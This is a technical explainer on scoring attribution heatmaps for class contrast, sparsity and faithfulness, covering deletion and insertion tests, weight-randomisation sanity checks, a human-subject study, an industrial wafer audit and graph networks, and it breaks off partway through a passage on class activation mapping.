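# Scoring attribution heatmaps for class contrast and sparsity

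## What a heatmap explanation is, and the two properties to be scored

An attribution heatmap is a coloured overlay that shows how much each part of an input mattered to a model's output for one class. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes such as "boxer", "tiger cat" and "airliner". Researchers compute heatmaps because nobody can read the reasons for an output from the network's millions of learned numbers.

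Inspecting heatmaps sometimes helps. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, but it scored only 82% on test photographs. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, they found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The retraining confirmed their reading of the maps. Looking at the maps alone is weak evidence, since even a network with random weights can produce maps that look right.

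Researchers have devised numerical scores for heatmaps, including scores for contrastiveness and sparsity. Contrastiveness is how much the heatmaps for different classes differ on the same input. Sparsity is how concentrated a heatmap's total value is in a few elements, wherever they are in the image.

### From pixels to probabilities

A colour photograph enters the classifier as an array of numbers, three per pixel. Layer after layer of arithmetic turns the array into one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A last step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With $S_c(I)$ for the logit of class $c$ on image $I$, the probability is

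$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{k} \exp S_k}$$

A toy classifier with three classes might give a photograph of a dog and a cat logits of 4 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for airliner. The exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Lowering the cat logit to 1 raises the probability of dog to 0.94, even though the dog and airliner logits stay the same.

Because of this coupling, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits to generate pictures representing a class. An optimiser can raise the probability of dog by lowering the logit of every other class. Their heatmaps also use the logit.

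A heatmap method takes a model, an image and a target class to be explained, and returns a number for each location in the image. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) writes the map as $\mathbf{A} = \Phi_f(\mathbf{I}, t)$, where $f$ is the classifier, $\mathbf{I}$ the image and $t$ the target class, by default the one with the highest probability. A map for "dog" is meant to show that the model's output for dog depends more on the bright pixels than on the dark ones, not where the dog is. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the road contributes to the output "car", a correct map marks the road, and it will lose points for this if it is graded against a hand-drawn box around the car.

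### Three ways to compute a map

The oldest of the three recurring methods is the input gradient. Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, in which each pixel has a fixed weight and the size of the weight is the pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the logit:

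$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_{\text{colour}} |w_{ij,\text{colour}}|$$

Each pixel's value in the heatmap is the largest absolute derivative of the class logit $S_c$ with respect to the pixel's three colour values. The cat's map uses the cat's logit. Because of the absolute value, a pixel that would lower the cat's logit if brightened counts as much as one that would raise it by the same amount.

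Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional network, the standard image classifier before transformers, holds in its late layers a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Selvaraju and colleagues give every feature map $A^k$ a weight, the average over its cells, numbered $p = 1$ to $Z$, of the gradient of the target logit $y^c$. They then add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU:

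$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_p}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The feature maps are the same for every class, and only the weights differ. Suppose three feature maps respond to muzzles, stripes and fur, with weights 2, −1 and 1 for dog and −1, 2 and 1 for cat. On the dog's muzzle, where the muzzle and fur maps are both 1, the dog heatmap is 3 and the cat heatmap is 0. On the cat's stripes, these values are reversed. On plain fur both heatmaps are 1, so they overlap there, which is correct if fur raises both logits. The heatmaps are coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and they stretch them to the size of the photograph.

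Attention rollout belongs to transformers, which cut the image into patches and, at each layer, update every patch with a weighted mixture of the others. Those weights are the attention. An extra element, the [CLS] token, collects information from the patches, and its final state feeds the classifying layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, designed rollout for language models, but the recipe carries over to images unchanged. Average the attention matrix $W_{att}$ over the layer's parallel attention heads. Mix it half and half with the identity matrix, because each layer also passes its input straight through. Then multiply the layers together:

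$$A^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,W_{att}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,\mathrm{Id}, \qquad \tilde{A} = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

If [CLS] gives 0.2 of its attention to itself, 0.6 to a dog patch and 0.2 to a cat patch, the mixed weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The multiplication adds up the weights along every route from a patch to [CLS], and the [CLS] row of the product is the heatmap.

Rollout does not depend on the class $c$. The attention weights are computed before the classifying layer produces any logits, so the map is the same whether one asks about a dog, a cat or an airliner. *Protego* (2025), on detecting manipulated images, notes that the result stays fixed when the target category changes, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes rollout as independent of which logit is highest. Making the map class-specific requires adding something, typically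 the gradient of the target logit with respect to the attention weights. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) uses rollout both with and without such gradients, and defends the plain version because each photograph in its dataset contains only one labelled object. That seems fair for studying where attention goes in general, but plain rollout cannot produce separate maps for a dog and a cat in the same image.

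Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions. On a task of predicting whether a verb is singular or plural, final-layer rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. On a sentiment model, its correlation with input gradients was 0.13.

### One photograph, three properties

The dog and cat come from Selvaraju and colleagues, whose example photograph shows a boxer and a tiger cat. Their Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and leaves out the dog, and the map for "boxer" does the reverse. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that blocks negative signals as they travel back through the network, gives nearly the same picture for both classes, so its maps have almost no contrastiveness. They may trace the contours of both animals well, but they don't show why the network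 gave "boxer" a higher score than "tiger cat".

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions a user might have, "why husky?" and "why husky and not shih-tzu?". It points out that a map that marks fur texture might help to tell a husky from a shih-tzu but still be irrelevant to why the model classed the image as a dog and not a cat.

A heatmap should be sparse for a similar reason. If it colours the dog, the cat, the sofa and the wall, it singles out nothing. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on scoring explanations, gives another reason, which is that people take in short explanations more easily than long ones. Sparsity is different from compactness, which is how close together the highlighted elements are. Ten bright pixels scattered over the photograph are as sparse as ten in a clump.

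Faithfulness is the third property and the most important. A map is faithful if the parts it highlights are the ones that drive the model's output. A map can be contrastive and sparse without being faithful. Suppose a classifier's output for "dog" depends entirely on a patch of grass, and its output for "cat" depends on a sofa cushion. A program that finds animal faces could paint a small red dot on the dog's nose for "dog" and on the cat's nose for "cat". The two maps would be close to perfectly contrastive and sparse, because they don't overlap and each covers a sliver of the image, but they would be unfaithful because neither nose affects the classifier's output.

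A faithful map can also score low. If a network relies on fur to score two animal classes, faithful maps for those classes will overlap heavily. If its score for a class depends on the overall colour of the scene, a faithful map has to be spread out.

Dembinsky and colleagues put the size of an explanation under "parsimony" and class contrast under "plausibility", both of which concern how well an explanation suits a human reader. They put deletion tests under "fidelity". One can measure the size of a map without access to the model.

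Selvaraju and colleagues also ran an experiment that I would interpret less favorably than they did if they had not cautioned elsewhere that faithfulness and interpretability can diverge.

Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat by amounts too small to see until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM maps for dog and cat still fell neatly on the two animals, which they took as a sign of robustness. But although the maps were distinct and tidy, neither explains why the network classed the photograph as an airliner.

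### Deleting and inserting pixels

Testing faithfulness requires changing the input and seeing how the model responds. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images one at a time and compared the resulting drops in score with their maps. The rank correlation was higher for Grad-CAM (0.254) than for Guided Backpropagation (0.168), but weak for both.

The usual procedure now is the pair of tests that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, deletion and insertion. Deletion goes as follows. Rank all pixels by their value in the map. Replace the top-ranked pixel with a neutral fill such as grey, run the classifier, and write down the probability of the target class. Replace the next pixel as well, run it again, and carry on until the whole image is grey. The score is the average of the recorded probabilities, which is the area under the curve they trace:

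$$\mathrm{del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(\mathbf{I}^{(k)}_{\mathrm{del}}\big)_t$$

Here $\mathbf{I}^{(k)}_{\mathrm{del}}$ is the image without its top $k$ pixels. A low score is good, because it means that the probability collapsed early.

In an invented example, the photograph is divided into four tiles: the dog's head, the dog's body, the cat and the sofa. The model gives "dog" a probability of 0.80 on the intact image. One heatmap ranks the head first and the sofa last, and another ranks the tiles in the opposite order.

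| Tiles removed | Head-first map | P(dog) | Sofa-first map | P(dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog's head | 0.30 | sofa | 0.78 |
| 2 | + dog's body | 0.10 | + cat | 0.90 |
| 3 | + cat | 0.15 | + dog's body | 0.67 |
| 4 | + sofa | 0.05 | + dog's head | 0.05 |
| Average | | 0.15 | | 0.60 |

The head-first map wins clearly. The probability of dog goes up in both columns when the cat disappears, which is the softmax coupling again.

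Insertion reverses the procedure by starting from an empty canvas, adding the pixels in order of rank, and averaging the probabilities, so a high score is now good. On a grey canvas, the head-first map gives 0.67, 0.90, 0.78 and 0.80, an average of 0.79, and the sofa-first map gives 0.15, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.80, an average of 0.34. Deletion tests whether the highlighted parts are necessary for the output, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient. The results can differ. In a photograph with two dogs, deleting one may barely change the probability, even though that dog alone would have been enough to produce the output.

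The scores depend heavily on the fill. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they started with a blurred copy of the image because a classifier may classify an oval region on a plain canvas as a balloon. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 15 heatmap methods on over 2,000 images and found that the methods' ranking by deletion score changed with the fill.

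They prove this happens even in a linear model. Setting pixel $x_i$ to zero changes the score by $w_i x_i$, so the best ranking orders pixels by weight times value. Adding random noise changes the score by $w_i$ times the noise, so the best ranking uses the weight alone. RISE, proposed by Petsiuk and colleagues, builds its maps by dimming pixels to zero, and it is among the methods that the zero fill favours in the linear case. Insertion rankings were steadier across fills, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score comes from images far from the network's training data.

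Deletion and insertion also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that as its maps became finer, deletion improved from 0.097 to 0.090 while insertion worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. But deletion does not measure sparsity. Both tests use only the order of the values, not their size, as Schinagl and colleagues point out. For example, a very sparse map with 0.94 on the dog's head and 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 on the other tiles has the same head-first order as an almost flat map with 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, so both score exactly 0.15.

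The deletion and insertion tests also don't measure contrastiveness, because each run follows the probability of a single class. Elisha and colleagues object that neither test measures whether a map separates one class from a similar one. A method that returned the dog's map for every class would still score 0.15 on "dog", and with the usual default of testing only the top class, the tests would not check its map for "cat".

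## Heatmaps that look right on a network with random weights

Deletion and insertion tests change the photograph but not the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, so that it could no longer tell a dog from an airliner, and computed the heatmap again for the same photograph. If the new map looks like the old one, the old one can't have explained anything the network had learned.

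In a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is the pair $(w_1, w_2)$, so randomizing the weights changes the map, as it should. In deep networks, some popular methods returned nearly the same map before and after randomization.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues mainly tested Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They re-initialised its weights in 17 steps, from the logits down towards the pixels, and recomputed every map after each step. They call this cascading randomisation. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the rest as trained. They repeated both tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

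They compared the maps using four measures of similarity. Two are rank correlations between pixel values, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares averages, variances and covariances within small windows. The fourth correlates the directions of edges in the two maps. As a check, they compared real gradient maps with pure noise on 50 photographs, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

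Randomizing the network's weights changed the gradient maps, so they passed the test. Guided Backpropagation maps didn't change, no matter how much of the network was randomized. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, didn't change either. In an Inception v4 network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map from the trained network was practically indistinguishable from the map for completely random weights.

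Adebayo and colleagues also concluded that Grad-CAM passed, but their SSIM results for Inception v3 make that verdict less clear-cut. Grad-CAM's curve is at the top of the plot, together with those of the two methods that failed.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. The bird in the photograph was still visible in the heatmap after several blocks of the network had been randomised. The rank correlation stayed high when computed on absolute values, but with the signs kept it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

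Multiplying the gradients by the image makes these heatmaps look right. If four pixels from a picture of a digit have values 0, 0, 1 and 1, multiplying them by random gradients of 0.5, −2, 1.2 and −0.7 gives 0, 0, 1.2 and −0.7. Only the digit's pixels are nonzero, so the digit is visible when the signs are ignored.

### Shuffling the labels

A network can also be trained successfully without learning any real relationship between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until the networks got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorised its training set and does no better than guessing on new images.

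The gradient maps of these networks differed substantially from those of properly trained ones, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed too, but still gave positive values to most of the digit. Someone who saw only the Integrated Gradients map from one of these networks could easily mistake it for a legitimate explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compare this test to randomly assigning diagnoses to CT scans, where a map that stays the same after the shuffling explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

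### Why an edge detector can pass for an explanation

An edge detector is an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with heatmaps of the same photographs and found a striking resemblance to Guided Backpropagation. People expect a bird classifier to use the bird, so a heatmap that only marks edges can look right to them because it traces the bird's outline.

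They show how this comes about in the simplest possible convolutional network. A single 3-by-3 filter $w$ slides over a grey image $x$, the ReLU sets negative responses to zero, and the network adds up what remains. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$, away from the border, is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. On a plain wall the nine values of $a$ around every pixel are the same, so the gradient is the same everywhere and the map is flat. Where the wall meets the dog, some of the nine are 1 and others 0, and the gradient takes a different value. The filter can be entirely random and the map will still trace the dog. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens in deep networks.

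*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) argues that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. The proof covers a network with one layer of $N$ random filters $w_i$, a ReLU, and random output weights $V_i$ for each class. At an image patch $y$, the plain gradient is the sum of $V_i w_i$ over the filters that respond positively to $y$. Half of the $V_i$ are negative, so the terms cancel and leave noise.

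Guided Backpropagation throws the negative $V_i$ away, and what remains no longer cancels. The filters that respond positively to a patch all point roughly in its direction, and their sideways components average out:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \max(V_i, 0)\; w_i\, \mathbb{1}[w_i^T y > 0] \;\approx\; \text{constant} \times \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

So the average points along the patch itself. Lay all the patches side by side and the photograph reappears, whatever class one asked about.

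This takes relatively few filters because the patches are small. For patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues calculate that an error below 0.1 requires at most on the order of a thousand filters. In a network where every hidden neuron takes the whole image as input, even 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse picture than 64 filters did in the convolutional network.

The proof doesn't apply to trained weights, so the explanation for those relies on observations of VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. Its early filters respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the Guided Backpropagation map. Backpropagating from any neuron in its first fully connected layer gives nearly the same picture, which is why the map hardly changes with the class. A very slight change to a photograph of a panda made VGG-16 classify it as a busby (a fur hat). The gradient map changed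 a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map barely changed.

They also loaded trained weights into the convolutional layers only and left the later layers random. The Guided Backpropagation map looked much the same as it did for the fully trained network. With every layer random, it reproduced the photograph in full detail, including the background. The map therefore depends on training in the convolutional layers, which determine which patches get through, but not on training in the later layers, which turn those patches into a class.

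### The dispute over the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed the similarity between heatmaps from random and trained networks to the task. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a trained network's map should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may well do so too. The two maps then agree even if the method is sound. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem because they tend to have one centred object.

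In their formulation, the task influences both the trained network and the images on which one compares the maps, so it confounds the comparison. With $S(x; M)$ for the map of image $x$ on network $M$, $M_t$ for a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ for a random one, the quantity to measure is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Adebayo and colleagues had measured the term for one natural task, and Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks. They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. On an intact digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from the map from a network with random weights.

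They also pasted together pairs of small ImageNet pictures, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and one from a group that included baboon. Each pair was labeled with the class of the picture from the first group. After fine-tuning, a ResNet18 classified about 77% of these pairs correctly. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso, while on a network with random weights they highlighted both pictures.

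That is a fair demonstration that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training, though it consists of example images without similarity scores. It also fits the account of Nie and colleagues better than it may seem to, because convolutional layers fine-tuned on a task where baboons never matter could filter them out before any class is involved. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that nobody should use a method that ignores the model, but that this requirement may be too weak to separate the methods people use.

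Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between two tests. In the first, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs one after another with blurred copies and measured the fall in class probability. Guided Backpropagation clearly did better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients. So did several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers in shares. In the second test, weight randomisation, Guided Backpropagation had done worse than the same gradient methods.

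They trace part of this to SSIM, which for two maps $A$ and $B$ is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{a + 2\,m_A m_B}{a + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\times\frac{b + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{b + v_A + v_B}$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are the averages and variances within a window, $\mathrm{cov}(A,B)$ is the covariance, and $a$ and $b$ are small constants. If one of the maps is noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the expression. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks look a lot like noise, which explains some of their success in the test.

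The other part of the explanation is that the test randomises layers from the top down, so the lower layers stay intact for most of it. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map must leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomised the rest with five different seeds. The LRP maps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and left lake and grass dark.

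Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues prove that when random weights mix a set of large activations with a set at least $K$ times smaller, the small ones rarely outweigh the large. For two sets of equal size and $K = 10$, their formula puts the probability of this happening at about 3%. Randomisation can have even less effect in residual networks, which have connections that copy a layer's input past it. When they randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the explanation barely changed, because most of the signal bypassed that layer.

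This is a good argument about partly randomised networks. It has less force for a fully random network, which has no trained layers to preserve the map, and Nie and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation still reproduces the photograph there. Binder and colleagues admit that the blurring test in which Guided Backpropagation did well also has problems, because it feeds the network partly implausible images and the result depends on how they are altered. They advised keeping the randomisation test, but only to check whether the map responds to the weights, and not to rank methods by the size of the response.

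### Two repairs, and a test that everything passes

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two modified tests, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) described them at greater length. To deal with noise, the smooth version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the photograph before comparing. It also randomises the network from the bottom up. As Binder and colleagues would have predicted, the gradient methods did worse, while Guided Backpropagation was barely affected. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removes most of the noise, noise accounts for a small part of the gap.

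The efficient version drops the comparison of maps altogether. It sorts the values of a map into bins and computes the entropy $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of values in bin $i$. The score is the relative rise in entropy from the original map $e$ to the map $\hat{e}$ of a completely random network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

An increase from 2.0 to 2.4 gives a score of 0.2. The score assumes that a faithful map should become more disordered when the network's weights are randomized. This avoids SSIM's problem with noise, but it misses changes that don't add disorder. A map that moved entirely from the dog to the sofa without becoming more disordered would score zero.

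The efficient version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad (a gradient map averaged over noisy copies of the input), reversing the original result. No method ranked first across all four combinations of network and dataset. Hedström and colleagues also tested a baseline that returned random values. It generally ranked lower than under the original test, as it should, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a variant of LRP ranked even lower, by small margins, which makes the ranking hard to rely on.

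They also scored the tests for reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. A test is reliable if its results hold when the images or the network are disturbed slightly but change when the disturbance is severe. In each of the 16 settings, one of the two repairs had the highest average score, the efficient version in nine and the smooth version in seven. The margins were often within the spread between repetitions, and the highest average was 0.74.

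The heatmaps from all ten real methods changed at least somewhat when the network's weights were randomized, so all ten methods pass the yes-or-no test. Even Guided Backpropagation passes, although its earlier failure made the test famous. Anyone who follows the advice of Binder and colleagues exactly will therefore reject none of the ten.

### How researchers use it in 2026

The test is still routine for new heatmap methods. Dembinsky and colleagues list it among the established measures of fidelity in their review. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, treats the weight and label tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for the task.

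Randomising the weights works well for checking a suspicion that heatmaps merely trace edges in the image. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) resemble the output of an edge detector, which is the warning sign from 2018. On 100 ImageNet photographs, maps made before and after randomising all the weights had a correlation of only 0.278, and their highlighted regions had an overlap of 0.042 (shared area divided by combined area). So the maps depend largely on the network's learned weights.

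The outcome can still depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a transformer's built-in maps before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests a clear failure, but the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

Cosine similarity is close to 1 for almost any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (1.1, 1, 1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1, 1, 1.1) rank the patches in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.99.

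A similarity score has to be compared with a baseline, and *GNN-VIEW* (2026) uses a sensible one, the similarity between maps from different random networks. It applies Integrated Gradients to a weather-forecasting network and randomises the weights with five different seeds. The trained network's maps resembled the random networks' maps less than those maps resembled one another. This was true for forecasts of Hurricane Laura, for 50 random targets, and for the 50 targets with the largest forecast errors. Training had evidently moved the maps away from those the architecture produces with random weights.

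There is no agreed procedure for the test, however. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) re-initialises ten randomly chosen layers and uses 32 pet photographs, while *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) re-initialises the last three layers of VGG16. Numbers from such different set-ups can't be compared. *Hidden Monotonicity* cites the objections of Binder and colleagues and uses the test only as a complementary check, but then describes the variant with the lowest similarity as performing best, the kind of ranking they had warned against.

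### What people conclude from a heatmap

Weight randomisation tests whether the map depends on the network, but not whether a person can do anything useful with the map. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), the largest work here on that second question, reports 19 online studies with 50 participants each, 950 in total. Most participants knew little about machine learning. Two of the four explanation methods it tested, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the image.

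In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. The photographs came from ImageNet or from a collection of 200 bird species. Class names were hidden so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

| Method and photographs | Right predictions that participants believed | Wrong predictions that participants believed |
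|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Kim and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, meaning that people tend to believe a prediction when it comes with an explanation. The small difference between the two columns is solid evidence that the heatmaps did little to help people spot errors. The high level of belief is harder to interpret, because no group judged the same predictions without heatmaps, and people who tend to answer "correct" when unsure would produce similar numbers.

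The other task avoids that problem. Participants saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own heatmap, and had to pick the correct prediction, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. Grad-CAM heatmaps helped somewhat when the network's own prediction was right but were close to useless when it was wrong. On birds, participants' accuracy was 71.2% in the first case and 26.4% in the second. On ImageNet, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%.

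Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of the four classes the network had predicted. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants got this right 53.6% of the time even when the network was wrong. The maps therefore contained information about which class the network predicted, but very little about whether the prediction was correct.

Kim and colleagues computed three automatic measures of how well the Grad-CAM maps fell on the labelled object, and found almost no correlation between these scores and participants' confidence. Participants still liked having explanations. They wanted an average accuracy gain of 6.2 percentage points to give them up in low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points in high-risk uses such as driving.

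*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the questionnaire for asking people to give fine-grained ratings of vague concepts. This criticism concerns the study's other two methods, which compare parts of a photograph with stored examples, and only slightly weakens the four-way choice between heatmaps. A more serious limitation is that the participants were not experts working with a tool they knew. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that bird experts would make a better test.

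### The same blob on every wafer

In factory inspection, experts would rely on such heatmaps. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, from May 2026, examines classifiers of silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into computer chips. Each image shows working and defective chips on a 64-by-64 grid, and the classifier assigns it to one of nine classes, such as a cluster in the centre, a ring at the edge or a scratch.

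A ResNet18 with added attention modules reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 (the average of its accuracies on the nine classes). Its Grad-CAM maps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes. They seemed to vary with the type of defect when laid over the wafers, but only because the wafers showed through. A DenseNet121 with the same accuracy had blobs in the lower corners.

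The judgement that the maps ignore the input rests largely on visual inspection, but the rank correlations between map and defects support it. They averaged 0.037 for the ResNet and 0.015 for the DenseNet, compared with 0.318 for attention rollout on a small vision transformer. The study rules out the obvious programming errors, such as vanishing gradients or the use of probabilities in place of logits. Low resolution may be part of the cause, because a standard ResNet18 or DenseNet121 reduces a 64-by-64 image to a 2-by-2 grid in its last layer, and Grad-CAM can hardly show anything finer than a quadrant from that.

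The networks did use the defects, but Grad-CAM missed the pixels that most affected their predictions. RISE, which tests thousands of partly masked copies of the image, found pixels whose deletion lowered the average probability to 0.091 for the ResNet and 0.130 for the DenseNet. With the Grad-CAM maps of the same networks, the averages were 0.486 and 0.544.

Weight randomisation might not have caught this. A blob whose position depends on the learned filters would probably move when the filters become random, so the method would pass. A stability test, which checks that the map stays similar after a small shift or rotation of the wafer, would not have caught it either, because a map that never changes gets the highest possible score. The DenseNet maps had a median stability of about 0.99.

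On deletion with zero fill, attention rollout on the transformer scored best of the networks' own heatmaps, at 0.221. When the study filled the deleted pixels with a blurred copy instead, rollout's score worsened to 0.693 and the ResNet's blob-like Grad-CAM maps came first with 0.559. According to the study, blurring a compact defect leaves enough of it for the transformer to recognise, so locating the defect precisely improves a map's score little.

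The ranking was different again in a smaller experiment, with one training run per network and 200 photographs of faulty products such as carpets and transistors. The transformer's rollout maps matched hand-drawn outlines of the defects best, with an overlap of 0.244 against 0.102 to 0.141 for the Grad-CAM maps of the other networks, but they also had the worst deletion score of the four, 0.770. An inspector choosing by eye would probably have picked the rollout maps, even though they were the least related to the network's output by the deletion test.

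## Molecules and scene graphs: contrastivity and sparsity as set overlap

The wafer study found its motionless blobs mostly by eye. A score that compares the maps for different classes would have flagged them, because maps that don't change from class to class have no contrast. *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) defined such a score for graphs, along with scores for sparsity and fidelity, its term for faithfulness.

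A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds, and a heatmap gives each atom a number. These heatmaps are even harder to judge by eye than those for photographs, because most people don't know which atoms should matter.

### Five tasks and one network

Three of the five tasks concern molecules. In BBBP, the network predicts whether a molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier (1,560 do and 470 don't). In BACE, it predicts whether a molecule inhibits the enzyme β-secretase, and in TOX21, whether it activates the oestrogen receptor.

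The other two tasks use scene graphs, whose nodes are objects in a photograph and whose edges are relationships between them. Pope and colleagues took these from Visual Genome, a set of photographs annotated by crowd workers, and sorted them by keyword into country or urban for one task and indoor or outdoor for the other. "Farm", "cow" and "sheep" counted as country, for example, and "downtown" as urban. Each object enters the network as 2,048 numbers, which a pretrained Inception v3 computes from the object's part of the photograph.

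All five tasks use the same design, a graph convolutional network with three layers. Each layer mixes every node's features with those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by learned weights and applies a nonlinear function. The last layer gives each node 512 features. The network then averages each feature over all $N$ nodes and adds up the averages with one set of weights per class:

$$e_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} F_{k,n}, \qquad y^c = \sum_k w_k^c\, e_k$$

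Here $F_{k,n}$ is feature $k$ at node $n$, and $y^c$ is the logit of class $c$. On test data, the networks rank a random positive example above a random negative one with probability at least 0.96 on four tasks and 0.88 on TOX21.

### Gradients, CAM and excitation backpropagation

The gradient map differs slightly from the one for photographs. Each node's value is the length of the vector of derivatives for its input features, with negative derivatives set to zero.

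Class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM, uses the weights of the last layer directly:

$$L^c_{\mathrm{CAM}}[n] = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c F_{k,n}\Big)$$

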